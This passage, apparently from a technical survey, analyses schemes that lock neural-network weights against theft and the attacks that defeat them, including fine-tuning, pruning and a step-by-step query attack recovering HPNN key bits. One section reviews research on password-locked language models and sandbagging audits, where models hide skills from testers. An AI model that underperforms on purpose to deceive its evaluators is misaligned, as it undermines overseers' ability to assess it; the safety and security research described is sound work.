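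Goldstein and colleagues also searched for the key by flipping random bits and keeping each change that raised accuracy. The search stalled below full accuracy. They attribute this to filters that belong to more than one pair, which makes the effect of one swap depend on others. A genetic algorithm, which combines the best keys found so far, didn't find the key either, but it brought AlexNet with the mixed lock to within about 4 points of full accuracy. They count this as a success for the lock because the key stayed secret, though a pirate would be satisfied with a model that accurate.

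Normalization layers may allow an easier attack, which the team did not test. These layers store the average and spread of each channel's values from training. If the owner swaps the filters but leaves the normalization layer unchanged, each stored average still belongs to the filter that was originally in that position. An attacker could run a few unlabelled images through the first layer, match each filter to its average, put the filters back in order and then repeat the process on the next layer. To prevent this, the owner would have to move the stored values along with the filters.

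### Removing the largest weights

CoreLocker withholds the most important weights instead of disguising them. The owner adds up the absolute values of the weights in each filter, then removes the filters with the highest sums and the weights in the next layer that act on their outputs. The removed weights are the key. A faster version ranks the filters by the scales in the normalization layers. Neither version needs training data.

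Accuracy depends heavily on which filters are removed. Wang and colleagues removed 5% of three networks that scored about 94% on CIFAR-10, and accuracy fell to 10%, the level of guessing. When they removed the same share at random, the networks still scored 85 to 88%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 72–76% to 1%, while random removal left it at 57–63%. The method also worked on transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. An image transformer fell from 81.4% to 1.4% on CIFAR-100, and BERT, a small language model, fell from 87.2% to 25.3% on a task with four classes.

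An owner can also remove fewer weights and publish the weakened model as a free sample. A 164-layer ResNet scored 51.9% on CIFAR-100 with 0.5% of its weights removed and 24.4% with 1% removed.

Wang and colleagues present several theorems as guarantees that the lock works, but the theorems prove less than the experiments show. One theorem limits how much the network's outputs can vary once the large weights are removed. In their later paper on AdaLoc, Wang and colleagues calculate that removing a fraction α of the weights in each of *L* layers multiplies the main term of this limit by at most (1 − α)ᴸ. For α = 5% and 12 layers, this guarantees only a reduction to 54% of the term's original value. Smaller outputs can still give the right answers, because halving every score does not change which score is highest. Another theorem is meant to show that the locked model's outputs must differ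 substantially from the original's, but it cannot guarantee this because it relies on Markov's inequality, which gives only a maximum for the probability of a large difference.

The key is also large. ResNet-152 has about 60 million weights, so a 5% key contains 3 million numbers, which take up 12 MB at 32 bits each. The AdaLoc paper puts the secure memory available to an enclave program at about 10 MB. Storing the numbers at half precision would make them fit but could reduce accuracy.

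Every CoreLocker customer has the same key, because the key consists of the model's own missing weights. The owner can encrypt it separately for each device, but one leak of the decrypted key still unlocks every copy. Removing a different 5% for each customer would be worse, because two customers could supply most of each other's missing weights. CoreLocker therefore avoids retraining, but it doesn't provide the individual keys that required it.

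### Altering a few hundred weights

A lock can do as much damage with far fewer changes if the owner calculates them. *NNSplitter* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2023) reduced an 18-layer ResNet to 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 by altering 275 of its more than 11 million weights.

They first choose a number *c* and a small margin ε, and allow changes only to weights that satisfy

|*w* − *c*| ≤ ε.

A program trained by reinforcement learning then proposes which filters to alter, and its reward rises as the network's accuracy falls. Within those filters, an optimiser changes the permitted weights to maximise the network's errors, with a penalty for each weight changed. The new values must stay within the model's normal range so that an attacker cannot find them by looking for outliers.

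Because all the altered weights were originally close to *c*, the owner doesn't need to store their exact values. The licensed device uses *c* for all of them, which introduces an error of at most ε per weight. The key consists of the 275 positions and *c*. A position among 11 million weights takes 24 bits, so the positions occupy 825 bytes, compared with megabytes for CoreLocker.

The two schemes also hide different information. An attacker facing CoreLocker can see which weights are missing but not their values, so Wang and colleagues advise against using secure memory to store the positions. An attacker facing NNSplitter needs the positions, and if he finds them, he has only the single value *c* left to guess.

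AdvParams is a 2023 scheme by Xue and colleagues. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the owner adds adversarial perturbations (changes calculated to harm the output) to selected weights and records their positions and original values as the key. Both AdvParams and NNSplitter need data to calculate the changes, while CoreLocker needs only the weights.

### Keeping the lock when the model changes

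Owners often fine-tune a model after releasing it, for example to add a new task. This can destroy the lock, since fine-tuning adjusts all the weights and may make the network work without the key. In AdaLoc, the lock that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, the key is again the largest 5% of the weights, but every later update changes only those weights, so the other 95% never adapt to working without the key.

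Wang and colleagues compared four locks on a 152-layer ResNet. They created each key for a model that recognised handwritten digits, then fine-tuned the locked model on other datasets. These are the results on CIFAR-100.

| Lock | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|
| AdvParams | 87.35% | 87.01% |
| NNSplitter | 87.35% | 86.20% |
| CoreLocker | 87.35% | 76.26% |
| AdaLoc | 88.88% | 1.02% |

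The comparison makes the older locks look worse than they are, because an owner could unlock the model, fine-tune it and lock it again, which is quick with CoreLocker. But every customer would then need a new copy of the whole model. With AdaLoc, the owner sends only the new key, which is a twentieth of the model's size.

Restricting the updates can reduce accuracy for licensed users. On CIFAR-10, AdaLoc reached 91.26%, compared with 94.27% for ordinary fine-tuning. On TweetEval, a test of classifying tweets by sentiment, one language model scored 66.2% with AdaLoc and 74.5% with ordinary fine-tuning. On several image datasets, however, AdaLoc did slightly better, perhaps because changing fewer weights reduces overfitting. Wang and colleagues did not test models that generate text or images, which they say may spread their abilities over more of the weights.

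The choice of weights matters for updating a network as well as for locking it. On a dataset of flower photographs, updating the largest 5% of the weights gave ResNet-152 an accuracy of 89.41%, while updating a random 5% gave 8.33%. A weight's update depends partly on the size of the signal that reaches it, and neurons with large weights tend to pass on large signals.

### Keys from a chip's own variation

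A PUF in a chip takes a string of bits, called a challenge, and returns a response unique to that chip. A designer can use it to protect an ordinary key. In the system Goldstein and colleagues outline, the PUF in a customer's chip produces a 192-bit private key, and the customer sends the matching public key to the model's owner. The owner locks the model with a random swap key and encrypts the swap key so that only the customer's chip can read it. The same procedure would work for any of the other locks.

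The PUF's responses can also serve directly as the key. Dorfmeister, Ferrarotti and colleagues (2026), in *A PUF-Based Approach for Copy Protection of Intellectual Property*, designed such a lock for industrial machines, where a rival might clone the hardware and copy the software onto it. They mention a scheme from 2017 that tied a network to the errors of one memory module, but it required separate training for every device. Theirs works on finished networks:

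1. Choose a random subset of the weights in one layer.
2. For each chosen weight, draw a random challenge and get the PUF's response.
3. XOR the weight's bits with the response, and put the result in the published model.
4. Store the weight's position and its challenge next to the model.

The target machine repeats the challenges and reverses the XOR when it loads the model. A cloned machine gives different responses, so it garbles the weights a second time. Unlike Deep-Lock's key bytes, the responses don't come from a master key. An attacker who learns one weight therefore learns one response, but can't use it to predict the others if the PUF is good.

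Dorfmeister and colleagues tested two image classifiers, a speech-command recogniser and a model that rates film reviews. Accuracy dropped sharply when they encrypted 5% of a layer, and they judge about 20% to be enough. The stored positions and challenges take 12 bytes per encrypted weight, three times the size of a 32-bit weight. For the digit classifier, 20% of the layer is about 20,000 weights, which would take 0.23 MiB, although the paper gives 2.3 MiB. They simulated the PUF and did not measure speed. Real PUF responses can vary slightly between readings, and a single wrong bit in a weight's exponent could change the weight enormously, so a working product would need error correction.

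Choosing the weights at random saves effort but weakens the lock. The published list identifies the encrypted weights, so an attacker can set them to zero. This might work well, since networks in the CoreLocker experiments lost little accuracy when 5% of their weights were missing at random. Much of the damage in the PUF tests may come from the garbled values, some of which are extremely large, rather than from the loss of the true ones. Dorfmeister and colleagues suggest encrypting the most influential weights, which would also help against this attack.

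*Integrated Architecture for Neural Networks and Security Primitives using RRAM Crossbar* (Singh, Zahoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a chip that gets its key from the same memory that runs the network. The memory is a grid of cells whose electrical resistance stores the weights. Input voltages drive currents through the cells, and the currents add up along each column to give the weighted sums. To make a key, the chip first applies a pulse that switches each cell with a probability of 50%, then applies a challenge and reads the currents. It uses the key to decrypt the weights and writes them over the random pattern.

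This procedure needs the same key every time, yet Singh and colleagues also use the same pulse to generate random numbers. The pattern would repeat only if it came from lasting differences between cells, not from variation between pulses. They report that the PUF was 100% reliable. Their demonstration multiplied numbers on a 16-by-16 grid, and they give no accuracy for a locked network with a wrong key. The PUF-keyed lock for binarized networks was tested more extensively, but researchers later recovered its key by querying an unlocked device.

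### Where the correct weights appear

Every licensed device has to compute with the correct weights or with something equivalent, and an attacker may be able to read them there.

| Lock | Where the correct weights exist in plain form |
|---|---|
| Deep-Lock | Wherever the device decrypts them, during each query |
| Filter swaps | Inside the NPU, after it has reordered them |
| CoreLocker | Wherever the owner chooses to restore the missing weights |
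| AdaLoc | The key weights in the enclave, the rest in normal memory |
| NNSplitter | The secret corrections in the enclave, the rest in normal memory |
| Dorfmeister and colleagues | In main memory, from loading onwards |
| Singh and colleagues | In the memory grid, as resistances |

The lock by Dorfmeister and colleagues is the easiest to defeat this way, since one memory dump on the target machine yields the whole model. They acknowledge this and limit their claims to attackers who study the stored files without running them. Decrypting each weight just before use and encrypting it again after would be safer but slower. With filter swaps, main memory never has to contain the correct order. Many models are too big for the chip's internal memory, so Goldstein and colleagues also encrypt any weights that leave the chip. An attacker then has to break the encryption before undoing the swaps.

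NNSplitter keeps its secrets in the enclave throughout. Ordinary memory holds the altered weights, and the processor uses them to compute each layer. The enclave then corrects the affected channels and passes the result back for the next layer. Because a convolution is a weighted sum, changing a filter's weights by Δ*w* shifts its output at each position by Δ*w* · *x*, where *x* is the patch of input values there. The enclave only has to subtract this amount.

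The inputs and the corrected outputs pass through ordinary memory. An attacker who records them can subtract the corrected output from the uncorrected one to get one linear equation in Δ*w* for each position. A 3-by-3 filter over 64 channels has 576 weights, and a 32-by-32 feature map supplies 1,024 equations, so a single image might reveal every change in the filter. Zhou and colleagues did not test this attack. They consider a thief who extracts the model, but not one who also records the values passing between layers on a licensed device. To stop the attack, the enclave would have to disguise those values as well as the weights.

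## Restoring a locked model by fine-tuning or pruning

An attacker who has the leaked file and a thief dataset, but no licensed device, can ignore the key and try to repair the weights, for example by fine-tuning them.

1. Fix the key at any value, such as all zeros. The locked model is now an ordinary network with bad weights.
2. Run examples from the thief dataset through it and measure the errors.
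3. Adjust the weights slightly to reduce the errors, and repeat for many passes through the data.
4. Keep the version that does best on a few examples held back from training.

The repaired model doesn't need the correct key because its weights have adapted to a wrong one. Repair should work best against locks that change only a few weights, such as NNSplitter, which changes 275, because almost all of the owner's trained weights are still in the file. It should work worst against Deep-Lock, which encrypts every weight and so leaves no trained values to start from.

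A pruning attack relies on the lock having garbled only a small share of the weights, and on the model staying accurate without them. The attacker looks for signs of tampering, such as unusually large values, sets the suspicious weights to zero and checks the accuracy on the thief dataset. Locks that choose at random which weights to garble are the natural target. When Wang and colleagues deleted a random 5% of the weights from three classifiers for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, accuracy fell from about 94% to between 82 and 91%. If a lock garbled 5% of the weights, an attacker who found and deleted them could expect similar accuracy without any training.

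NNSplitter counters this by keeping its altered weights within the normal range. CoreLocker leaves no garbled weights to find, because it sets the weights it removes to zero. When Wang and colleagues tried the attack on CoreLocker, pruning 20% of the weights restored no accuracy, and pruning 40% restored 1.04 points on one network, 0.52 on another and none on the third. They take this as evidence that the lock is robust, but deleting more weights cannot bring back missing ones, so the attack would have failed even if the lock had been easy to break in other ways.

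### What a new network learns from the same data

An attacker benefits from the locked weights only if fine-tuning them produces a better model than training a new network on the same thief dataset. If the fine-tuned model is worse, the attack was poor and the result shows little about the lock.

Papers on key locks usually compare the attacked model with the correctly unlocked one, rather than with a network trained from random weights on the same data. Research on learning from few labelled examples gives rough figures for that second comparison. On CIFAR-10, ordinary networks trained from random weights reach a little over 50% accuracy with 1,000 labelled images and about 80% with 4,000. On CIFAR-100, they reach about 55% with 10,000. These figures can shift by several points with the architecture and training method, so only large differences from them are meaningful.

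### Sign flips and altered weights

Alam and Mukhopadhyay cite the HPNN paper's finding that an attacker with 10% of the training data can fine-tune a locked model to 82.43% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST (6,000 images) and 78.53% on CIFAR-10 (5,000 images). A new network trained on the same number of CIFAR-10 images would do about as well. Li and colleagues cite the same paper's finding that fine-tuning from a random wrong key takes more computing than training a model from scratch. Both results support the claim by Chakraborty and colleagues that HPNN resists fine-tuning, at least for the networks they tested.

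Fine-tuning is unlikely to correct a flipped filter, even though the filter is wrong by only one bit, because it changes weights in small steps. To correct a filter with 2,304 weights, it would have to move every one of them through zero, and the model might get worse on the way. Training is more likely to find another use for the filter. Fan and colleagues saw something similar in passport layers, where scales that started with the wrong sign tended to keep it. The protection still depends on how many neurons the owner locks. The ResNet with 196 locked neurons worked almost perfectly with wrong keys, so an attacker didn't need to repair it.

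Locks that alter a few weights appear to leave models more usable without the key. For AdaLoc, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned locked 152-layer ResNets on new datasets and measured how well the models worked without the key. For comparison, the last row of the table gives the accuracy of the unprotected 18-layer ResNets that MaungMaung and Kiya trained on the full datasets.

| Lock | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
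|---|---|---|---|
| AdvParams | 87.19% | 91.80% | 87.01% |
| NNSplitter | 90.29% | 93.40% | 86.20% |
| CoreLocker | 81.71% | 80.07% | 76.26% |
| None, new ResNet-18 | – | 95.45% | 77.67% |

The CIFAR-100 column is the most informative. On it, the AdvParams and NNSplitter models beat the new network by about nine points. They had started from weights trained on ImageNet, and much of the benefit of that training evidently remained after locking. The CoreLocker model did no better than the new network. The comparison is rough because the architectures differ. The CIFAR-10 column cannot be used to detect a leak, since even the models with the key (94.27%) scored slightly below the new network.

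AdaLoc's own figures in this experiment, 1 to 10%, do not measure resistance to fine-tuning, because the team never trained the weights outside the key.

### Scrambled images and feature maps

The two researchers who designed the scrambling locks also attacked them, using thief datasets of several sizes. AprilPyone and Kiya tested the feature-map locks and the image locks with blocks two pixels wide (*M* = 2), and MaungMaung and Kiya tested the image locks with *M* = 4. The table shows the accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 30 passes through the attacker's images.

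| Lock | 100 images | 500 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, shuffling, *M* = 2 | 33.89% | 70.69% | 78.01% | – |
| Image, negative/positive, *M* = 2 | 16.84% | 58.17% | 75.00% | – |
| Image, FFX, *M* = 2 | 44.32% | 75.45% | 80.86% | – |
| Feature map after first convolution | 18.47% | 55.38% | 69.42% | – |
| Feature map after layer group 1 | 22.37% | 66.90% | 78.54% | – |
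| Feature map after layer group 2 | 21.75% | 66.38% | 74.94% | – |
| Feature map after layer group 3 | 20.84% | 74.59% | 80.99% | – |
| Feature map after layer group 4 | 87.43% | 73.28% | 94.63% | – |
| Image, shuffling, *M* = 4 | 12.69% | 38.33% | 46.73% | 86.31% |
| Image, negative/positive, *M* = 4 | 10.57% | 37.25% | 47.41% | 87.06% |
| Image, FFX, *M* = 4 | 10.15% | 32.30% | 40.52% | 86.04% |
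| Image, all three, *M* = 4 | 11.15% | 39.59% | 48.13% | 83.27% |

A new network trained on 1,000 images would reach a little over 50% accuracy. All eight locked networks in the upper part of the table ended far above that, so their weights helped the attacker a great deal. Even the most resistant, which was locked on the first feature map, reached 69.42%.

The lock after group 4 failed almost completely, though it has the most possible keys. The layers before the shuffle form a working network whose outputs already separate the ten classes well. The attacker only has to learn a new final layer, which has 512 weights and one bias for each class, or 5,130 parameters in all, and a hundred images were nearly enough for that. The drop to 73.28% with 500 images is probably a fault in the training, because an attacker with 500 images could have used only 100 of them.

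The *M* = 4 locks look much stronger. With 1,000 images, the attacked models did no better than a new network, and with 10,000 they reached 83 to 87%, about what anyone could get with that much data. The CIFAR-100 results are similar, at 55 to 61% with 10,000 images. But the attack had two flaws. First, the attacker scrambled his images with a forged key before training on them. MaungMaung and Kiya wanted to see whether a thief could replace the owner's key with his own, but a thief who only wants a working classifier would use plain images, which are easier to learn from. Second, fine-tuning on small datasets lowered accuracy. The FFX model scored 18.38% with wrong keys before the attack and 10.15% after fine-tuning on 100 images. On plain images, it had scored 37.06% without any fine-tuning.

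A better attack would keep the published weights fixed and train only a small layer in front of them. Shuffling and negative/positive treat every block the same way, so a layer that maps each block's 48 values to 48 new ones could learn to imitate the secret scrambling. This layer would have 2,352 parameters (48 × 48 weights and 48 biases), compared with about 11 million in the whole network. Neither paper tested this. Chen and colleagues used a similar attack on passport layers, training only the missing scales and shifts, and it worked well with 1,000 images.

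MaungMaung and Kiya also considered a thief who wants the model for a different task. They took models locked for CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned them on plain CIFAR-10 images.

| Stolen model | Last layer trained | Whole network trained |
|---|---|---|
| No lock | 72.85% | 90.60% |
| Shuffling | 44.14% | 83.46% |
| Negative/positive | 36.70% | 83.52% |
| FFX | 52.29% | 86.18% |
| All three | 26.47% | 71.10% |

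The first column shows how useful the stolen layers are as they stand. The locks made them much less useful for ordinary images, though still better than guessing. The second column is harder to interpret as a measure of theft, because the new ResNet-18 reached 95.45% on CIFAR-10. A thief with all the CIFAR-10 training images would have done better by training a new model, even if the stolen one had no lock. Fine-tuning would still have saved him some computing, since it took 25 passes through the data, compared with 200 for training the new network.

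### Missing weights

The fine-tuning results for CoreLocker are much lower. Wang and colleagues attacked three CIFAR-10 classifiers that scored about 10% without the key and repeated each attack three times with different random images. The table gives the average gain in percentage points.

| Network | 5% of the data | 10% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-40 | 17.23 | 23.90 |
| ResNet-164 | 15.98 | 25.09 |
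| VGG-19 | 15.08 | 29.52 |

With 5,000 images, the attacker therefore reached an accuracy of 34 to 40%, while a new network trained on the same images would have reached about 80%. Because the attack did worse than training from scratch, it cannot establish how much the remaining 95% of the weights would help an attacker.

A possible weakness of the fine-tuning attack is that it can leave the removed weights at zero. CoreLocker removes a filter and the weights in the next layer that act on its output. If the filter's bias is also zero, its output is always zero, so those next-layer weights get no gradient. Because they are zero too, no gradient reaches the filter through them, and it stays dead however long training continues. The attacker could avoid this by first filling the gaps with small random numbers. He could also rescale each layer to offset the smaller values that result from removing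 the largest weights. Dead filters alone don't explain such low accuracy, since a network that has lost 5% of its filters can still learn. The training settings were probably also poorly suited to the damaged network.

The AdaLoc test has the same problem. Even with 20% of the training data (10,000 images for each CIFAR dataset), the attacker never got above 6.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, 26.6% on CIFAR-10 or 28.3% on Fashion-MNIST. The same number of images was enough to raise the accuracy of models with *M* = 4 image locks to at least 83% on CIFAR-10 and 54% on CIFAR-100. Wang and colleagues allow their attacker to use distillation, pruning or adapters (small trainable layers added to a network), but they tested only fine-tuning. For the other three, they rely on CoreLocker's analysis, and its attack experiments covered fine-tuning and pruning.

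### Encrypted weights

Alam and Mukhopadhyay gave their attacker 10% of the training data for each of three datasets, and fine-tuning never raised a Deep-Lock model's accuracy above chance. One of the datasets was MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Even a small network trained from random weights learns to classify these digits well from 6,000 examples, so the attacker would have done better on MNIST by training a new network than by fine-tuning the locked one.

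The size of the encrypted numbers can explain this. If the lock encrypts all four bytes of a 32-bit floating-point weight, the eight bits that set the number's size become effectively random, and about a quarter of the weights are larger than 10¹⁹. At that size, the numbers the format can represent are trillions apart, so a training update of 0.01 is lost to rounding. About one weight in 256 is not a finite number. That is about 340 of the digit classifier's 86,166 weights, and a single one can make every output meaningless.

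An attacker can fix this by replacing the encrypted weights with small random numbers, but that means training a new network. Deep-Lock's real score in this test is therefore the accuracy a new network reaches when trained on 10% of the data, which is well above guessing. Deep-Lock's advantage over HPNN in a fine-tuning attack is much smaller than the gap between 10% and 78.53% accuracy suggests, and may be close to zero.

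If an owner encrypts only some layers to save time, the rest of the network stays useful. *Device-Bind Key-Storageless Hardware AI Model IP Protection* (2022) describes a lock with a PUF-derived key and tests it on small networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Fine-tuning recovered less accuracy when more layers were encrypted. When only one layer of a convolutional network was encrypted, encrypting the first reduced accuracy least and gave the least resistance to fine-tuning. A first convolutional layer usually has few weights and detects simple features such as edges, so an attacker can relearn it from little data.

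SCCH (2024), an Austrian research centre that built a machine-bound lock with industrial partners, similarly lists fine-tuning of partly encrypted models as a major threat to its own design, but considers attacks that use known weights unlikely to succeed. The centre encrypts only some of the weights because decrypting all of them would slow the product down.

### Language models that hide a skill behind a password

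A language model can recover a hidden skill from far less data than any of these classifiers needed. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password, to find out whether safety testers can uncover abilities that a model does not show. Although the models are not commercial locks, they show what happens when the published weights contain the whole skill.

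To lock a model, the researchers trained it on good answers to prompts that included the password, and on a much weaker model's answers to the same kinds of prompt without it. In the programming test, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters learned to imitate the bad code of Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion, unless the prompt included the password. The researchers then tried to unlock the models without the password by fine-tuning them on correct solutions, mostly from GPT-4.

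On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single correct solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 solutions were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model less to learn from. A new network would learn almost nothing about programming from four solutions, so the skill must already have been in the weights. The team also fine-tuned the locked models on the weak model's answers, which were no better than what the locked models already produced. This still slightly raised the share of correct answers on two of the four tasks, apparently because training disturbed the lock without teaching the skill.

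In one experiment, the team locked a model's skills in both programming and mathematics, then fine-tuned it on examples from only one of the two. Its performance recovered in both, even when each subject had its own password. Locking each ability with a separate key therefore may not stop an attacker who has good examples for one from unlocking them all.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the unlocked models did better than Llama 7B but often remained far below their performance with the password. An attacker who has no good examples but can tell right answers from wrong ones can use reinforcement learning. In one version, the model generated 640 answers, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the skill in programming but worked poorly in mathematics, where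 the locked model, which imitated Pythia-1B, almost never produced a correct answer to reward. Reinforcement learning failed completely when the locked model produced random text, so an owner could block this method by making the locked output meaningless.

These locks might be shallow because they were added by fine-tuning a finished model, so Greenblatt and colleagues also trained 18-million-parameter models from scratch with the password in the data from the start. The task was to apply a chain of simple functions to four digits, and the models learned to skip half of the 32 functions when the password was absent. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data as unlocking models locked after training, but the amount was still small.

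Later work also found fine-tuning effective. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that training recovered hidden abilities in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. It warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of their own goals. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls fine-tuning on correct examples a strong method for recovering hidden abilities and the most widely adopted one.

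*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) put password locks on eleven models and tested an alternative to fine-tuning. The method records a model's internal values when it answers well and when it answers badly, compares about 40 pairs of these recordings, then shifts the values towards the good answers. For password locks, the good recordings come from runs with the password. A safety researcher who built the lock has these recordings, but a thief does not, so fine-tuning remains the more practical attack for a thief. The method does not work well on a "circuit-broken" model, whose extra training diverts the internal values that the hidden skill would normally use. An owner could add similar training to strengthen a password lock, although the skill might still be in the weights.

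A password lock removes nothing from the file, so the attacker only has to change how the model responds without the password. If the owner has removed or encrypted the weights that a skill depends on, the attacker must retrain the model on examples to recover the skill. This is fairly easy for a small image classifier, because a few thousand pictures are enough to train a fairly good replacement. A large language model learns from trillions of words, which an attacker's few thousand examples cannot replace. A lock that forced the attacker to train from scratch would therefore protect almost all of a language model's value.

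## Recovering the key by querying an unlocked device

A thief who owns a licensed device can try to recover the key itself. The SAT attack does this for circuits, but it doesn't apply directly to neural networks, which calculate with real numbers. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker would have to describe the network with mixed-integer linear constraints, which combine real-valued variables with variables that can only be 0 or 1.

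A standard way to describe one neuron, with pre-activation value *z* and output *a*, is

*a* ≥ 0, *a* ≥ *z*, *a* ≤ *Ms*, *a* ≤ *z* + *M*(1 − *s*),

where *s* is 0 or 1 and *M* is a number larger than *z* can ever get in size. If *s* is 0, the constraints force *a* to be 0, and if *s* is 1, they force *a* to equal *z*. Every neuron needs its own *s*, and every query adds a new copy of the whole network, because the hidden values depend on the input. Li (2023), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness for Mission-critical Systems with Formal Methods*, attacked a version of AlexNet with 716,554 neurons. Ten queries to that network would already mean more than seven million 0-or-1 variables. Li and colleagues consider it infeasible to solve for the whole key at once, although they did not try it.

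In the earlier example of a network with two sign flips, the four possible keys gave four different outputs for the same input, so one query was enough to identify the key. The answers to a few queries may contain enough information to determine a 196-bit key too, but comparing them with the outputs of 2¹⁹⁶ candidate networks would take far too long, so the attacker needs a way to find the key bits separately.

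### One neuron at a time

The attack that Li and colleagues published in 2024 uses the critical points of HPNN's locked neurons. A neuron's critical points are the inputs that make its pre-activation value exactly zero. The key bit determines whether the sign of that value is reversed, which makes no difference at zero, so an attacker can find a neuron's critical points without knowing its key bit. The attacker still needs the key bits of the earlier layers, because they affect the values that reach the neuron. The attack therefore recovers the key one layer at a time, starting with the first hidden layer.

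To find the key bit of neuron *j* in layer *i*, the attacker does the following.

1. Draw a random straight line through the space of possible inputs. Using the published weights and the key bits found so far, calculate the neuron's pre-activation value at points along the line. When two neighbouring points give opposite signs, halve the interval between them repeatedly until the value is almost zero. The result is a critical point, *x*°.
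2. Note which neurons in the earlier layers are active at *x*°, meaning that their pre-activation values are positive. Very close to *x*° the same neurons stay active, so all the layers up to the target act like a single matrix, *A*.
3. Solve *Av* = *e*ⱼ, where *e*ⱼ is a list with a 1 in position *j* and zeros everywhere else. Moving the input in the direction *v* then changes the pre-activation value of neuron *j* and of no other neuron in its layer.
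4. Query the device at *x*°, *x*° + ε*v* and *x*° − ε*v*, where ε is a small number.
5. If the output changes at *x*° + ε*v*, the key bit is 0. If it changes at *x*° − ε*v*, the key bit is 1. If it changes at neither, try another critical point.

The attacker can do the first three steps on his own computer, without querying the device. For the first hidden layer, *A* is the layer's weight matrix. To get *A* for each later layer, he sets the rows of inactive neurons in the previous layer's *A* to zero and multiplies the result by the later layer's weights.

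The last step works because ReLU lets only positive values through. With a key bit of 0, a step forward makes the neuron's value positive, and the change passes on towards the output. A step back makes the value negative, so the neuron still outputs 0. A key bit of 1 swaps the two cases. The change can reach the output if at least one path of active neurons leads there. In most networks, such a path nearly always exists because each neuron feeds so many others.

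### A worked case

Consider a network with two inputs, two locked hidden neurons and the output *y* = 3*a*₁ + *a*₂. The biases are zero, and the hidden layer's weight matrix is

*A* = [[1, 1], [1, −1]].

Before the lock changes any signs, the weighted sums are *x*₁ + *x*₂ for neuron 1 and *x*₁ − *x*₂ for neuron 2. To change only neuron 1's sum, the attacker needs an input change *v* with *v*₁ + *v*₂ = 1 and *v*₁ − *v*₂ = 0, which gives *v* = (1/2, 1/2). The input (1, −1) is a critical point of neuron 1 because the neuron's weighted sum there is 1 − 1 = 0.

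Suppose the key bits are 1 for neuron 1 and 0 for neuron 2. With ε = 0.1, the three queries give these results:

| Input | Sum for neuron 1 | Sum for neuron 2 | Device's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (1.05, −0.95) | 0.1 | 2 | 2 |
| (0.95, −1.05) | −0.1 | 2 | 2.3 |

The output changed only on the step back, so neuron 1's key bit is 1. The device turned −0.1 into 0.1, and multiplying by the output weight of 3 gave 0.3. Neuron 2 cannot have caused the change, whatever its key bit, because its sum stayed at 2.

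For neuron 2, the direction is (1/2, −1/2), and (1, 1) is a critical point. The device outputs 0 at that point, 0.1 after a step forward and 0 after a step back, so this key bit is 0. The attacker has needed three queries per bit so far. At that rate, doubling the key length only doubles the number of queries.

The test depends on small steps and precise answers. Li assumes that the network calculates with 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, and warns that the shorter formats increasingly used in industry could make the attack less reliable. A device that accepts only ordinary images, with 256 levels of brightness per pixel, could have a similar effect because rounding could remove the small steps.

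### Layers that are too wide

If the network has a third hidden neuron with weights 1 and 0, that neuron's sum is *x*₁. Changing only neuron 1's sum would then also require *v*₁ = 0, which contradicts *v* = (1/2, 1/2). The attacker can adjust only two inputs, so he cannot change all three sums independently.

The same happens in any layer that is wider than an earlier one. Inactive neurons make it worse because they pass nothing on, and in a network with random weights about half the neurons in a layer are inactive for a given input. The simplest network in the 2024 tests has 784 inputs and hidden layers of 256 and 64 neurons. Even 128 active neurons in the first hidden layer are enough to control the 64 in the second, and the test found every key bit. In the other three networks, the test failed for some neurons in some layers.

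For those neurons, Li and colleagues replace the sign that the key bit controls with an adjustable multiplier between −1 and 1, starting at 0. The attacker sends random inputs to the device, records its outputs, and adjusts the multipliers in small steps by gradient descent until his copy gives similar outputs. He keeps the published weights and the key bits he has already found fixed. When a multiplier comes close enough to 1 or −1 during training, he settles its key bit. He takes the remaining bits from the signs of the other multipliers. The attack needs no thief dataset because the device's outputs serve as the training data.

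Training produces guesses, and one wrong bit would put the critical points of later layers in the wrong places. The attacker can use this to check his guesses. He assumes that they are right, calculates critical points for the neurons in the next layer, and queries the device around each one. A ReLU makes the output bend at a critical point. One way to detect a bend is to query three evenly spaced inputs and calculate

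*f*(*x* + *d*) − 2*f*(*x*) + *f*(*x* − *d*),

where *f* is the device's output and *d* is a small step. The result is zero if the output follows a straight line. In the worked case, the bend at (1, −1) gives 2 − 4 + 2.3 = 0.3. If the guessed bits are right, the device's output bends at most of the predicted points. If they are wrong, it almost never does, because a bend is very unlikely to lie at exactly those inputs by chance. The last hidden layer has no later ReLU layer to check against, so there the attacker compares his copy's outputs directly with the device's.

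If a layer fails the check, the attacker flips the bits he is least sure of, those whose multipliers ended closest to zero. He tries single bits, then pairs, then groups of three, repeating the check each time. This is practical only if few bits are wrong. There are 341,376 ways to choose three wrong bits from 128, although starting with the least certain bits should shorten the search. On the networks in Li's dissertation, training left at most three wrong bits in any layer.

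Li and colleagues prove that the attack always ends with a correct key, assuming that the check is never wrong. However, the check accepts a layer when only most of the predicted bends appear. The proof also allows up to 2ⁿ checks for a layer with *n* key bits, as many as trying every key for that layer would take, so the evidence that the attack is fast comes from the experiments.

### What the attack recovered

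Li and colleagues locked four networks with HPNN and attacked them on a workstation with one graphics card. Two of the networks, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with only fully connected layers and a small convolutional network called LeNet, classify the handwritten digits of MNIST. The other two, an 18-layer ResNet and a vision transformer, classify CIFAR-10 images. The full attack recovered every key bit in all 12 tests. The table also shows how many bits the attacker found by training multipliers for the whole network at once, without the other steps.

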